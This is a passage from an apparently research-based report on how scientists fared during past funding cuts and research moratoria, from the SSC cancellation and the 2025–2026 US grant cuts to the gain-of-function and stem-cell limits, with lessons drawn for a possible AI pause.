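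The travel this arrangement required did not suit everyone. Mann chose neutrino research partly because he did not want to travel to Europe constantly. Gilchriese led the Berkeley group for about 14 years, then stepped down partly because he was tired of going to CERN.

The long wait for data was a bigger problem for young researchers. The LHC produced no collisions until well over a decade after the SSC's cancellation, and a postdoc who spent that time only building instruments would have had no results to publish from them. Gilchriese's group found it hard to recruit postdocs for this reason, and solved the problem by letting them divide their time between building ATLAS and analysing data from CDF, an experiment already running at Fermilab. This was possible only because Congress had left the other colliders running when it cancelled the SSC.

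At least one senior figure went abroad. Maury Tigner, who had led the SSC's original design team in the 1980s, left his Cornell professorship in 1994 and worked in Beijing on a Chinese collider. WordDisk's *Maury Tigner* doesn't say whether the cancellation influenced his move. He returned to Cornell in 2000 and ran its particle physics laboratory until 2006.

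## US researchers in grant gaps and in the federal cuts of 2025 and 2026

Nobody tracked most of the people who lost their jobs when Congress cancelled the SSC. Tham and colleagues studied a far smaller shock much more closely. They used payroll, tax and census records to follow the staff of American biomedical laboratories whose main federal grant ran out before it was renewed.

The R01 is the NIH's standard award for a research project. It supports a laboratory for several years, after which the scientist in charge can apply to renew it. Even a successful renewal can arrive late, for example when Congress has not passed a budget on time. Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, measured how R01 laboratories cope with these delays. From three months before the delay to a year after it, they halved their spending, and in the worst month they cut it by more than 90%. Most of the saving came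 from payments to employees. Laboratories with other grants cut less.

### Where staff went after a gap of more than 30 days

In laboratories with only one R01 grant, a funding gap of more than 30 days raised the share of staff not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40%, compared with similar laboratories whose funding continued. The share must therefore have been about 10.5% with a gap and 7.5% without one.

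About half of the extra 30 appear to have left the country permanently, judging partly from the 2020 census. They were 90% less likely to publish in a given year, so most seem to have stopped doing research rather than continued it abroad. Some were probably foreign postdocs whose visas depended on their jobs.

People who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than staff whose laboratories had continuous funding. Doctoral students and postdocs were the most likely to leave the country and stop publishing. Their earnings also fell the most, along with those of other staff who were not professors. Temporary staff were also the most exposed at Edinburgh in the 1970s.

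These effects are large for a delay that ended with the laboratory getting its money. Late renewals may have gone to weaker laboratories. A constant difference in quality would not distort the comparison, but the estimates would be too high if the interrupted laboratories were already in decline. This is still some of the best evidence on researchers leaving. Alignment organisations that depend on a single funder could be just as vulnerable to a short funding gap.

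### Grants and staff lost since January 2025

The Trump administration began cancelling and freezing research grants soon after it took office in January 2025, saying that it was ending waste. The Associated Press report *Meet the researchers leaving the US because of Trump's funding cuts* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites a tracking tool's total of up to $174 billion by October 2026. This upper limit seems to cover federal grants in general, so the loss to science was probably smaller.

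Counts of grants are more useful. *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025), by the think tank ITIF, gives them for the NIH. *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of reporting by *Nature*, gives them for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research outside medicine. The R01 figures and earlier NSF averages marked "about" are calculated from percentages in these sources.

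| Grants | Number | Earlier yearly average | Change | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, all grants, 2025 | 12,588 | 16,099 | −22% | ITIF |
| NIH, R01s only, 2025 | about 4,200 | about 5,500 | −24% | ITIF |
| NSF, new grants, 2026 (forecast in August) | about 6,100 | about 11,300 | −46% | 文 |
| NSF, new social science grants, 2026 (to August) | 84 | about 760 | −89% | 文 |

The NSF figure would be the lowest in more than 40 years, but it overstates the fall in funding. The agency used to pay most grants in yearly instalments. In 2026 it began paying nearly all new grants in full upfront, and it paid off what it still owed on old ones. The same budget therefore funded fewer new grants. Researchers who already had a grant may have been safer than before, but those who needed a new one were much less likely to get one.

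The NSF also withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research over the past year, about a fifth of the agency's main research budget, according to a New York Times finding quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). An NSF employee told *Nature* that much of the withheld money was going to a programme for fields such as advanced materials and AI. Sociology, economics, political science, archaeology and geography had received no new NSF grants by August.

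The agencies lost staff as well as money. The health department announced in March 2025 that it would cut about 1,200 jobs at the NIH, and the administration also reduced the NSF's workforce. A reliable total is hard to give because some people took buyouts, others resigned and the agencies rehired some of those they had dismissed. Christine Stawitz chose to leave the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which studies weather, climate and fisheries, after it asked her to remove references to climate change and diversity from websites. She is now a research software engineer at the University of Birmingham in England.

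### What courts and Congress restored by late 2026

In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that the NIH had terminated hundreds of grants illegally. He ordered the government to restore funding for some of them (Waldman 2025, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*). Two months later the Supreme Court paused the part of his order that restored grants.

University of California researchers did better. In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal against orders to restore roughly $1 billion of their grants, according to CalMatters' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026). CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026) reports that the administration had ended the grants because it said they did not fit the president's priorities, including those on diversity,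 equity and inclusion. Other researchers were still in court, including seventeen who had filed a class action against the NIH in September (the complaint is in Protect Democracy's *Salles v. National Institutes of Health*, 2026).

A court could restore a grant too late to save a laboratory's staff. In a survey of nearly 1,000 NIH-funded researchers, only 35% of those whose grants the government had cut or delayed said they had all their funding back by the end of 2025. More than a quarter of all respondents had laid off members of their laboratory. If a gap of little more than 30 days is enough to lose people, many postdocs will have left by the time a court restores a grant months later.

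Congress protected research budgets better than the research they were meant to fund. It gave the NSF $8.75 billion for 2026. For 2027 the president requested about $3.96 billion, a cut of 55%, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group. A House committee proposed $7 billion and a Senate committee about $8.83 billion. By early December they had not agreed, and the government was running on a temporary budget that would expire on 11 December.

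The 2026 budget gave the NSF's main research account $7.18 billion, the same amount as in 2024. But Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, found that the agency's six traditional research divisions had lost 16% of their money over those two years. The social sciences lost 40% and biology 27%, while a newer division for technology and commercial partnerships gained 46%. Congress had told the agency not to cut any division by more than 5%.

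### How many said they might leave

The best-known figure on researchers leaving the United States comes from a *Nature* poll in March 2025, in which 75.3% of about 1,600 respondents said they were considering leaving the country (Eos, *Majority of Polled Scientists Considering Leaving United States, Signaling Brain Drain*). *Nature* had invited people to respond through its website, newsletter and social media. One of its editors said the sample did not represent American researchers in general (Rascius, 2025, *75% of scientists in US weigh leaving amid Trump 'disruptions to science'*).

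Nobody knows how much this biased the result, but the effect could easily be large. If researchers who were thinking of leaving were five times as likely to answer as those who were not, a true share of 37.5% would have produced a poll result of 75%. If they were ten times as likely, the true share would have been about 23%.

Early-career researchers in the poll were about as likely to be considering leaving as respondents overall. Nature reported that 548 of 690 postgraduate researchers (79%) were considering it, as were 255 of 340 PhD students (75%). The figure for all respondents was also 75%.

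The March 2025 survey by Azoulay and colleagues is better because they chose whom to ask. AAU, which represents leading American research universities, says the young scientists who replied came from 770 laboratories at 134 institutions, so a few unhappy laboratories cannot have dominated the results. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than remembered feeling that way six months earlier, but 72% still thought they were likely to stay in the United States. If they act as they expect to, universities will lose more of them to other jobs at home than to other countries.

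A smaller Yale study, described in CIDRAP's *Survey*, had similar results. Of 175 early-career doctors who also do research, 58% were considering leaving academic medicine within two years and 44% were considering a move abroad. The funding cuts can't explain all of this, because many of these doctors could earn a good living by treating patients full time, and they named low pay and the difficulty of balancing work and family among their problems.

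US scientists sent 32% more applications for jobs abroad through *Nature*'s jobs site in the first three months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. This is a real change in behaviour, since applying for a job takes more effort than answering a poll, but one person can send many applications and most applications fail.

### Who has moved so far

When Ramakrishnan reported in October 2026 on scientists who had moved abroad, there was still no national count of them. The strongest evidence of actual departures was AIP's survey of new physics PhDs, which found that 2025 graduates had left at the highest rate in 30 years. A business coalition reported in April 2026 that more than half of the states had lost scientists to foreign recruitment programmes, but that doesn't show how many each state had lost.

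The best-documented moves are those of individual researchers. James Letts and Maria Maldonado, married biologists at the University of California, Davis, had to lay off a scientist while they waited for a delayed grant, and have since moved to Monash University in Australia. Letts is Canadian and Maldonado is Argentine, so they had already changed countries for their careers. Halley Froehlich, whose family has been in America since the 1700s, studied the effects of climate change on seafood at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and moved to the University of Helsinki. She worried about future funding for her research, but she had been concerned about gun violence and school safety even before the cuts began.

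The Boston Globe's *‘My scientific career is essentially over.’* (2026) describes three departures from Massachusetts that would look alike in a count of people leaving their institutions. A Harvard cancer scientist was moving his laboratory to Texas, so the United States lost only the time the move took. An expert on ageing lost a university job and found a research post with a city government in New York. The third, a specialist in women's health, went to Canada because she was exhausted by changes in immigration policy, rather than because of a funding cut.

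It is also hard to tell from public lists of emigrants why people left. Scientists Leaving USA's *America's Brain Drain* is an online database of named scientists who have moved to Canada, Europe and China. It includes the chemist Charles Lieber, whom a jury convicted in 2021 of making false statements about his ties to China. He had strong reasons to look for work outside the United States whatever happened to federal grants. The database is useful for finding examples, but its length is a poor measure of the size of the outflow, because nobody knows what share of departures it includes.

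The clearest national change is that fewer people are starting out. Major research universities accepted 15% fewer doctoral applicants for autumn 2026 than for the year before, Ramakrishnan reports from AAU's admissions data. New international enrolment at all levels had already fallen by 17% in autumn 2025, according to AAU's *Scientific Talent in America* (2026). At least part of the 2026 decline happened because universities offered fewer places, unlike the drop in engineering enrolment after Apollo. An American science doctorate often takes five or six years, so most of the missing graduates would have finished in the early 2030s.

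### Recruitment schemes in Europe, Canada and Asia

Foreign governments and universities started competing for American researchers within weeks of the first cuts. The table gives the sums and targets they announced. Most of the schemes are also open to researchers from outside the United States.

| Scheme | Announced | Money | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aix-Marseille University, France | March 2025 | €15 million | 15 to 20 researchers |
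| European Commission | May 2025 | €500 million for 2025–2027 | No headcount |
| United Kingdom, Global Talent Fund | June 2025 | £54 million over five years | 60 to 80 researchers |
| Japan | June 2025 | ¥100 billion | No overall headcount |
| Canada | December 2025 | C$1.7 billion over a decade or more | More than 1,000 researchers |

There is much less information about how many people these schemes have hired. Aix-Marseille received nearly 300 applications for its 15 to 20 places, and its first eight recruits had arrived by the end of June 2025. Canada, France, Belgium and Finland have publicised recruits from American institutions, but Ramakrishnan gives no totals. *After Trump's reelection, these U.S. scientists found jobs in the U.K.* (Hamilton, 2026) profiles three researchers who were moving to British universities. China has attracted some very senior people. Omar Yaghi, who won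 a Nobel Prize in chemistry in 2025, left Berkeley in 2026 to direct an AI laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

Foreign schemes can take some of the best-known scientists, but good offers are expensive, and most researchers who lose their funding will have to find something else in the United States. Froehlich, who came to Helsinki through a Research Council of Finland programme, has about $3 million guaranteed over five years. If every recruit cost as much, the European Commission's €500 million would pay for roughly 200. The NIH alone made about 3,500 fewer awards than usual in 2025, and many awards support several people.

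This also limits how much the schemes can help science as a whole. They mainly suit people who could lead a research group. A foreign university that wants an established researcher has less reason to hire the postdocs and doctoral students, who lost the most in the study by Tham and colleagues, unless their supervisor brings them along.

### What will take years to find out

It is too early to say how many people have left research. Someone who lost a job in 2025 may still have papers coming out in 2027, and getting access to tax records and linking them to university payrolls takes time. Tham and colleagues also needed census data to identify emigrants, and the next census is in 2030.

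The grant-gap study's figure of 3 in every 100 staff can't be applied directly to the 2025 cuts. In an ordinary year, a postdoc whose laboratory runs out of money may find work in another laboratory nearby, which is much harder when many laboratories are short of money at once. A terminated grant may also never come back. Both differences suggest that the 2025 cuts will cause larger losses. On the other hand, companies and foreign universities can hire only a limited number of people at a time, and some researchers may stay in badly paid temporary posts because they can't find anything better elsewhere.

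Because the cuts were uneven, economists may be able to measure how many researchers left their field as a result. A study could compare two biology laboratories with similar records, only one of which lost its grant. Comparing social scientists, who lost nearly all new NSF funding in 2026, with AI researchers, whose work the agency continued to support, would be less reliable. AI researchers can easily get well-paid jobs in industry, and many would leave universities even with secure grants.

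The funding disruption was also still going on in December 2026. The White House budget office had proposed a rule that could give political appointees more control over which projects get funded, and Congress had delayed a final decision on it until that month. Researchers waiting to see whether conditions improved had not yet had to decide whether to leave.

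## Biologists under the moratoria on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function experiments

Researchers under a safety ban usually have to stop particular experiments but keep their salaries, unlike the American scientists who lost grants in 2025. Biologists have paused experiments in this way several times since 1974, usually expecting to resume once better rules existed. These pauses are the closest in form to an AI pause, although they were small and other work in the surrounding fields continued.

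### The voluntary halt of 1974 and the guidelines of 1976

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments, because they feared that bacteria carrying foreign genes might spread disease. The letter had no legal force, but researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead under suitable precautions. The halt had lasted about seven months, and there is no sign that anyone left molecular biology because of it. A biologist who put off one experiment could easily do others in the same laboratory.

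In June 1976 the NIH turned Asilomar's conclusions into guidelines for the research it paid for. They sorted experiments by risk and assigned them to four levels of laboratory security, from P1 to P4. Work with mammalian genes generally needed one of the top two levels. Few universities had a P3 laboratory, and P4 laboratories were rarer still. Biologists without a suitable laboratory therefore still could not do some of the experiments that were allowed again.

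### The ban in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory when the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, learned about it from a newspaper. He held a public hearing in June 1976 and hoped for a two-year ban on gene splicing. The city council chose three months instead and created a board of nine citizens, according to *From Controversy to Cure*. The council later extended the ban by about three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The ban applied only to P3 and P4 experiments, and early in 1977 the council replaced it with local safety rules.

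David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT who had signed the 1974 letter, predicted in December 1976 that many top researchers would leave Cambridge unless the council lifted the ban. Mcginn (1976), in *Nobel Laureate Predicts Exodus Due to DNA Ban*, found little support for this at Harvard. The head of the biology department knew of nobody who would leave. A historian of science suspected that Baltimore was trying to pressure the citizens' board, which had not yet finished its work. The only Harvard researcher directly affected so far had already left.

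### Tom Maniatis: five years away

That researcher was Tom Maniatis, who had just become an assistant professor and needed to work with mammalian genes. James Watson, another signatory of the 1974 letter, offered him space at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State. Harvard MCB's *Tom Maniatis*, a profile by his former department, describes five people working there in a former kitchen. Maniatis told Mcginn that the ban would have caused "insurmountable problems" for his research and that he might not return even if the city lifted it.

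The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) then offered him a job. He was reluctant to go until he read in the *New York Times* that Cambridge had extended its ban. He left for California a month later, in 1977, the year the ban ended, and returned to Harvard in 1981. A news item from Harvard MCB says that the ban lasted until 1981, but this looks like a mix-up with the year he returned. Harvard lost one of its most promising young biologists for about five years because of a ban that lasted six or seven months.

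Maniatis did well out of the move. He had no teaching or administrative duties at Cold Spring Harbor, and his group there copied a complete mammalian gene transcript for the first time. His years at Caltech were probably the most productive of his career. He had escaped the city's rules but not the federal ones, so he had to build a containment laboratory at Caltech as well. His story may be unusually happy, because biographies, like the Edinburgh interviews, favour people who succeeded.

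His moves also helped to spread tacit knowledge. He recalls in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Tom Maniatis* that cloning techniques were hard to master unless one worked in Boston or the San Francisco area and could walk down the hall to ask for help. Watson invited him back from Caltech to Cold Spring Harbor to teach a summer course, then persuaded him to turn the course notes into a manual. *Molecular Cloning* came out in 1982 and became the standard reference. It was written by people who had used the methods themselves, and it explained them in enough depth for readers to work out what had gone wrong. Tacit knowledge can therefore be partly recovered if the people who have it write it down while they are still practising.

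### Walter Gilbert: a year at MIT and a month in England

Walter Gilbert, a senior Harvard biologist who was trying to make bacteria produce insulin, kept his post and borrowed other people's laboratories. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported in November that he had spent the past year using MIT's P3 laboratory because Harvard's was still unfinished, well over a year after Cambridge lifted its ban. Under this arrangement, his group produced rat insulin that July.

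Human insulin was harder, because the guidelines were stricter about human genes. In August 1978 Gilbert took a group of students and postdocs to England. *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (Chira, 1978) attributes the trip to Britain's less stringent regulations. But Gilbert says in DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert* that they went because his team could use a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment. They flew over with everything they needed and worked there for a month.

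The attempt failed because rat DNA on a dirty piece of equipment had contaminated the human material before the team left Harvard, and they ended up with the code for rat insulin. They planned to try again in January. The same mistake would also have spoiled the experiment at home, but there they could probably have repeated it within weeks instead of waiting five months for another trip.

Genentech, a young competitor near San Francisco, produced human insulin first, in that same August, according to Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin*. It used synthetic genes, which the guidelines treated more leniently than genes from human cells. A researcher who could reach the same goal by a less restricted route had a large advantage over one who had to travel.

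Some of the industry did go abroad. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) describes a fear among researchers and investors that a patchwork of American rules would cripple biotechnology. For a time Congress seemed likely to set up a national commission for biology like those that regulated atomic energy. Senator Edward Kennedy, the bill's sponsor, put off action in September 1977, and the NIH's advisers soon began to relax the guidelines. The fear lingered, and Biogen, which Gilbert co-founded in 1978, started out in Geneva. Xconomy mentions others who left the country but doesn't say how many, and the named cases are too few to call an exodus.

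### The halt on bird-flu work and the funding pause of 2014

The next halts were on gain-of-function research. In 2011 two groups, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, produced H5N1 bird-flu viruses that could spread between ferrets through the air. The results caused an outcry, and in January 2012 the leading researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt, which ended up lasting a year.

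The US government imposed its own pause on 17 October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories. It stopped giving new money to projects likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. Under HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), researchers on federal contracts had to stop these experiments, while those on existing grants were only asked to stop.

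The NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause. The final count was 21, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Officials could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security, and they let ten projects continue. The breakdown below combines figures that The Blaze (2017) took from the *New York Times* with figures from Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses*.

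| Virus | Projects paused at first | Exempted | Still paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| MERS | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 10 | 11 |

The gain-of-function pause affected a tiny part of virology. In a briefing for Congress, *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, Shea (2014) noted that the NIH's infectious disease institute had written to at least 14 institutions about the original 18 projects. The institute had issued 1,008 grants in 2013.

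The pause affected more than the experiments it was aimed at. Kawaoka told NPR (2014) that he would suspend H5N1 studies the government had already approved, and that he needed advice on whether other projects could continue. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist at the University of North Carolina, had been altering the MERS virus to make mice ill, because researchers needed an animal in which to study the disease. He told WFDD, a public radio station, that he was not trying to change how the virus spread. Neither man knew at first exactly what he had to stop. The exemptions suggest that officials had initially restricted too much research.

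Biologists still had plenty of permitted work during the gain-of-function pause. It did not cover computer modelling, work on isolated genes or most tracking of flu in the wild. Researchers could also study natural strains, as long as they did not expect the work to make the strains more dangerous.

The government expected its review to take 12 months, but it took 38. The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the health department published a new procedure for reviewing such projects. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that experts welcomed the change but thought it left important questions open, including how to publish the results responsibly. In 2018 the government approved H5N1 projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier, the two best-known researchers in the field, who had stayed in it through six years of interruptions.

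Much less is known about their staff. Shea warned in 2014 that researchers might leave this kind of work for lack of money, or that the work might move to countries with fewer restrictions. Nobody seems to have checked whether either happened. The pause lasted 38 months, about as long as many postdoctoral posts, so someone hired in 2014 for one of these projects would probably have moved to another project or job before the pause ended.

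Any departures would be hard to detect. If each of the 11 projects had employed ten people, and they had left at the rate Tham and colleagues found after short grant gaps (3 in every 100), three or four people would have left. Even ten times as many would not show up in national statistics, though losing that many could have been serious for a specialty this small.

### The suspensions of 2025 and the policy of July 2026

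President Trump ordered a new halt to "dangerous gain-of-function" research on 5 May 2025. NIH (2025) announced in June that it would end support for certain foreign projects and suspend other research that met the definition. By late July it had suspended more than 40 awards, and Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. An NIH official had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

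These restrictions were much broader than those of 2014. The suspended projects included work on tuberculosis, which scientists do not usually consider a likely cause of a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics. Some other suspended projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using any pathogens. These examples come from a report in *Science* that the Chinese news site Huxiu published in translation (虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026)).

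The order had called for a new policy within 120 days, but the White House took more than 14 months. The policy it released in July 2026 bans federal money for seven kinds of research on any pathogen, including attempts to recreate extinct ones. It also bans funding for work on "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. An independent board will judge doubtful cases, so that agencies no longer review projects they fund. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal money and be barred from new life-science grants for five years.

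The suspended projects remained on hold while agencies prepared guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension will end once the board exists and agencies have issued their guidance. Agencies have 120 days to do so, a deadline that CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* puts in mid-November. A copy of the policy from ASPR (2026), the health department's preparedness office, instead allows 180 days, which would run into January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still showed the NIH's guidance as pending and the research as paused.

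Even then, only the projects the board clears will be able to restart, and those that meet the definition will permanently lose federal support. Researchers on these projects have been waiting since mid-2025 without knowing whether their work will resume. That is a strong reason to look for another job, though no figures yet show how many have done so. It would also be hard to separate the effect from that of the wider federal cuts.

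Researchers outside the suspended projects may also change their plans. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, told *Science* that scientists often cannot predict the result of an experiment, so they cannot be sure it will stay within the rules. She thinks the policy will have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, is less critical but also worries that the policy's vague wording could discourage harmless work.

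### How the halts compare

| Halt | Expected length | Actual length | Who or what it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Until a conference | About 7 months | Researchers worldwide, voluntarily |
| Cambridge, 1976–77 | 3 months | 6 or 7 months | P3 and P4 work in one city |
| H5N1, 2012–13 | 60 days | 1 year | Leading laboratories in several countries, voluntarily |
| Influenza, SARS and MERS, 2014–17 | 12 months | 38 months | US federal money |
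| "Dangerous" gain-of-function, from 2025 | 120 days to a new policy | At least 18 months | US federal money |

Every halt that began with a stated length or deadline lasted at least twice as long as planned. Five cases are too few for a reliable forecast, but the reason for the delays is likely to recur. Each halt was supposed to end when people agreed on something, usually a set of rules, and agreement took longer than they expected. Maniatis seems to have understood this, and took the Caltech job when he saw the first deadline slip, although the ban turned out to have at most a few months left. An AI pause that ended when regulators approved new safety standards would have the same problem, so researchers might reasonably plan for a much longer wait than the official one.

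Few biologists visibly left during these halts, probably because most of those affected could stay in the same laboratory, on the same salary, and study something closely related. Maniatis was the exception because he was setting up a new laboratory around the experiments that Cambridge had banned. The people most at risk in an AI pause may therefore be junior specialists who have just committed themselves to the restricted work. Alignment researchers could be in a better position, since a pause would presumably allow their research unless it depended on training new frontier models.

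Differences between countries mattered less than one might expect. Gilbert went to Britain because he could do one experiment there, and came home after a month. The 2014 pause, like the earlier limits on embryonic stem-cell research, applied only to federal money. Scientists with private or foreign funding could legally continue during the pause, although the government asked them to stop too. The 2026 policy goes further by barring federal money for research in China and some other countries, and officials are considering how to control privately funded work in the United States. American rules like these still cannot stop a scientist who takes a job abroad funded by a foreign government.

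## Stem-cell scientists under the US funding limits of 2001

In 2001 President George W. Bush limited which stem-cell research federal money could pay for. Few scientists appear to have moved abroad in response, although many Americans feared they would and Britain, Israel and Singapore allowed the same work. The scientists had plenty of time to leave, because the limits lasted more than seven years, much longer than any of the halts on recombinant DNA or gain-of-function experiments. American research fell behind for about three years and then mostly recovered.

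Embryonic stem cells come from very early embryos and can turn into any of the body's roughly 200 cell types. Scientists hoped to use them to study how the body develops and to treat illnesses such as Parkinson's disease and type 1 diabetes. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin was the first to isolate human ones, in 1998. Scientists can grow isolated cells into a line, a supply that keeps dividing and that other laboratories can share. Making a line normally destroys the embryo, which is why research on human embryonic stem cells (hESC research) was so controversial.

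### What federal money could pay for

Since the mid-1990s Congress had barred federal money from research that creates or destroys human embryos, so Thomson relied on funding from a company, Geron. In August 2000, under President Clinton, the NIH decided it could fund research on stem-cell lines that others had made with private money. It invited applications and planned to review them on 25 April 2001. Levine (2006) recounts in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* that the agency cancelled the meeting a few days beforehand because the new administration wanted to reconsider the policy.

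Bush announced his decision on 9 August 2001:

| Work | Federal money | Private or state money |
|---|---|---|
| Research on a line made before 9 August 2001 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Research on a line made later | Barred | Allowed |
| Making a new line | Barred | Allowed |

The second row shows the main change from Clinton's guidelines, which would have let the NIH pay for research on a new line as long as private funders had paid to make it.

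Bush's policy was also the first to put federal money into hESC research, because the NIH under Clinton had asked for proposals but never made a grant. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) reports that by 2005 the government was spending about $24 million a year on it, out of roughly $550 million for all stem-cell research. Scientists therefore had more federal money for this work than ever before, though less than they had expected a year before the policy.

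Bush had said there were more than 60 approved lines, but five years later scientists could use only 21. All of them had grown on mouse cells, which made it harder to turn discoveries into treatments, and older lines tended to develop genetic abnormalities.

Research on newer lines was legal but awkward, because most academic biologists depended on federal grants and could not use federally funded rooms or equipment for it. Anyone who wanted to study both approved and newer lines had to run two physically and organisationally separate laboratories. A university with generous donors could build a second laboratory, but scientists elsewhere often had to use only the approved lines or study something else.

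### Roger Pedersen's move to Cambridge

The best-known emigrant was Roger Pedersen, a stem-cell scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, who moved to Cambridge in England. Levine points out that Pedersen decided to leave before the policy existed, though people soon linked his move to the August announcement because the news had come out in July 2001. Pedersen said political uncertainty was threatening his research. At the time, the NIH had put all hESC applications on hold, and nobody outside the government knew whether Bush would ban federal funding altogether.

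So Pedersen left because of a rule that might be imposed, much as Maniatis took the job at Caltech when Cambridge, Massachusetts, extended its ban. Pedersen's move is weak evidence about the effect of the limits Bush chose, which were milder than many scientists had feared.

### How far American research fell behind

Furman and colleagues studied who was building on the field's early discoveries. Counting American papers would not have shown whether the policy did any harm, because hESC research was growing almost everywhere. They started from a list of important stem-cell papers that the NIH had compiled in June 2001. Seventeen were about human embryonic cells, and 16 of those were in the citation database they used. They reasoned that almost anyone continuing this research would have to cite at least one of the 16. For each year from 1996 to 2007, they counted the citing papers with a corresponding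 author in the United States and those with one elsewhere.

American scientists might have been losing ground in biology generally, so Furman and colleagues needed a comparison field. They chose RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. It also took off in the United States in 1998 and caused similar excitement, but no government restricted it. The two fields used such different methods that scientists could not easily switch between them. The comparison was a form of difference-in-differences that used ratios instead of subtraction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for each foreign paper on hESC research, Americans published 1 before the policy and 0.48 afterwards, while in RNA interference their output fell from 1 to 0.80. American hESC research would then be at

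0.48 ÷ 0.80 = 0.60

of its expected level, a shortfall of 40%.

The American shortfall was 35% to 40% over the years after the policy began, and most of it came between 2001 and 2003. Furman and colleagues also used unrelated papers from the same journals and papers on other kinds of stem cell as comparison groups. The table gives the shortfall against each group. Figures in brackets are too uncertain to rule out a shortfall of zero.

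| Comparison group | 2001 | 2002–2003 | 2004–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | −51% | −59% | −29% |
| Other papers in the same journals | −37% | −46% | −23% |
| Other stem-cell research | (−28%) | −36% | (+5%) |

The fall in 2001 seems too early for the policy to have caused it. Bush announced the policy in August, and Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. They attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the presidential election, but Bush's victory was only settled in December 2000, so that uncertainty could hardly have affected papers published in the first half of 2001. Chance may have played a part, since the margin of error on the 51% estimate runs from about 24% to 69%. Their yearly estimates also put American research more than a third behind in 1999, before the election and the policy, though that figure is only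 just distinguishable from zero. The low point in 2003, when American output was about 60% below expectation, fits the timing of the policy much better.

The results are weaker when the comparison is with other stem-cell research. Furman and colleagues give this comparison less weight because scientists could switch from human embryonic cells to mouse or adult cells. But switching should have increased American output in the comparison group and made the shortfall look bigger. The smaller gap might mean that the dispute put Americans off all stem-cell research, or that the United States was losing ground in stem cells for reasons unrelated to Bush's policy. If it was already losing ground for other reasons, the comparison with RNA interference overstates the damage.

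In all three comparisons, American stem-cell research recovered after 2003. By 2007 it was 21% below the level predicted from the comparison with RNA interference research, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

### Why elite universities recovered sooner

The shortfall averaged about 33% at the top 25 American universities and 46% at other American institutions. After 2003 the top universities recovered almost fully, while the others recovered only partly.

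Private money probably explains much of the difference. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Several of its professors ran separate laboratories for hESC research so they could keep their federal grants for other projects. Furman and colleagues think private funding for the field was about as large as public funding, though they had to base this on announced pledges. The universities still needed a few years to raise the money and build the laboratories, which would explain why even Harvard's peers fell behind at first.

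Working with foreign collaborators also let American scientists stay in the field without emigrating. A scientist in Boston could leave the barred part of a project to a partner in Israel and do the rest at home, just as American physicists built detectors in the United States for the Large Hadron Collider. Papers that Americans wrote with colleagues abroad fell in 2001 but not afterwards, while papers with only American authors fell further and for longer.

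Both solutions depended on money or contacts that not everyone had. In an AI pause, alignment researchers at well-known universities might likewise find new funders fairly quickly, while those at small organisations could struggle even if their work stayed legal.

None of these figures counts people. There would have been fewer American papers whether scientists gave up hESC research, spent two years building a second laboratory or never entered the field.

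### The study that found no overall effect

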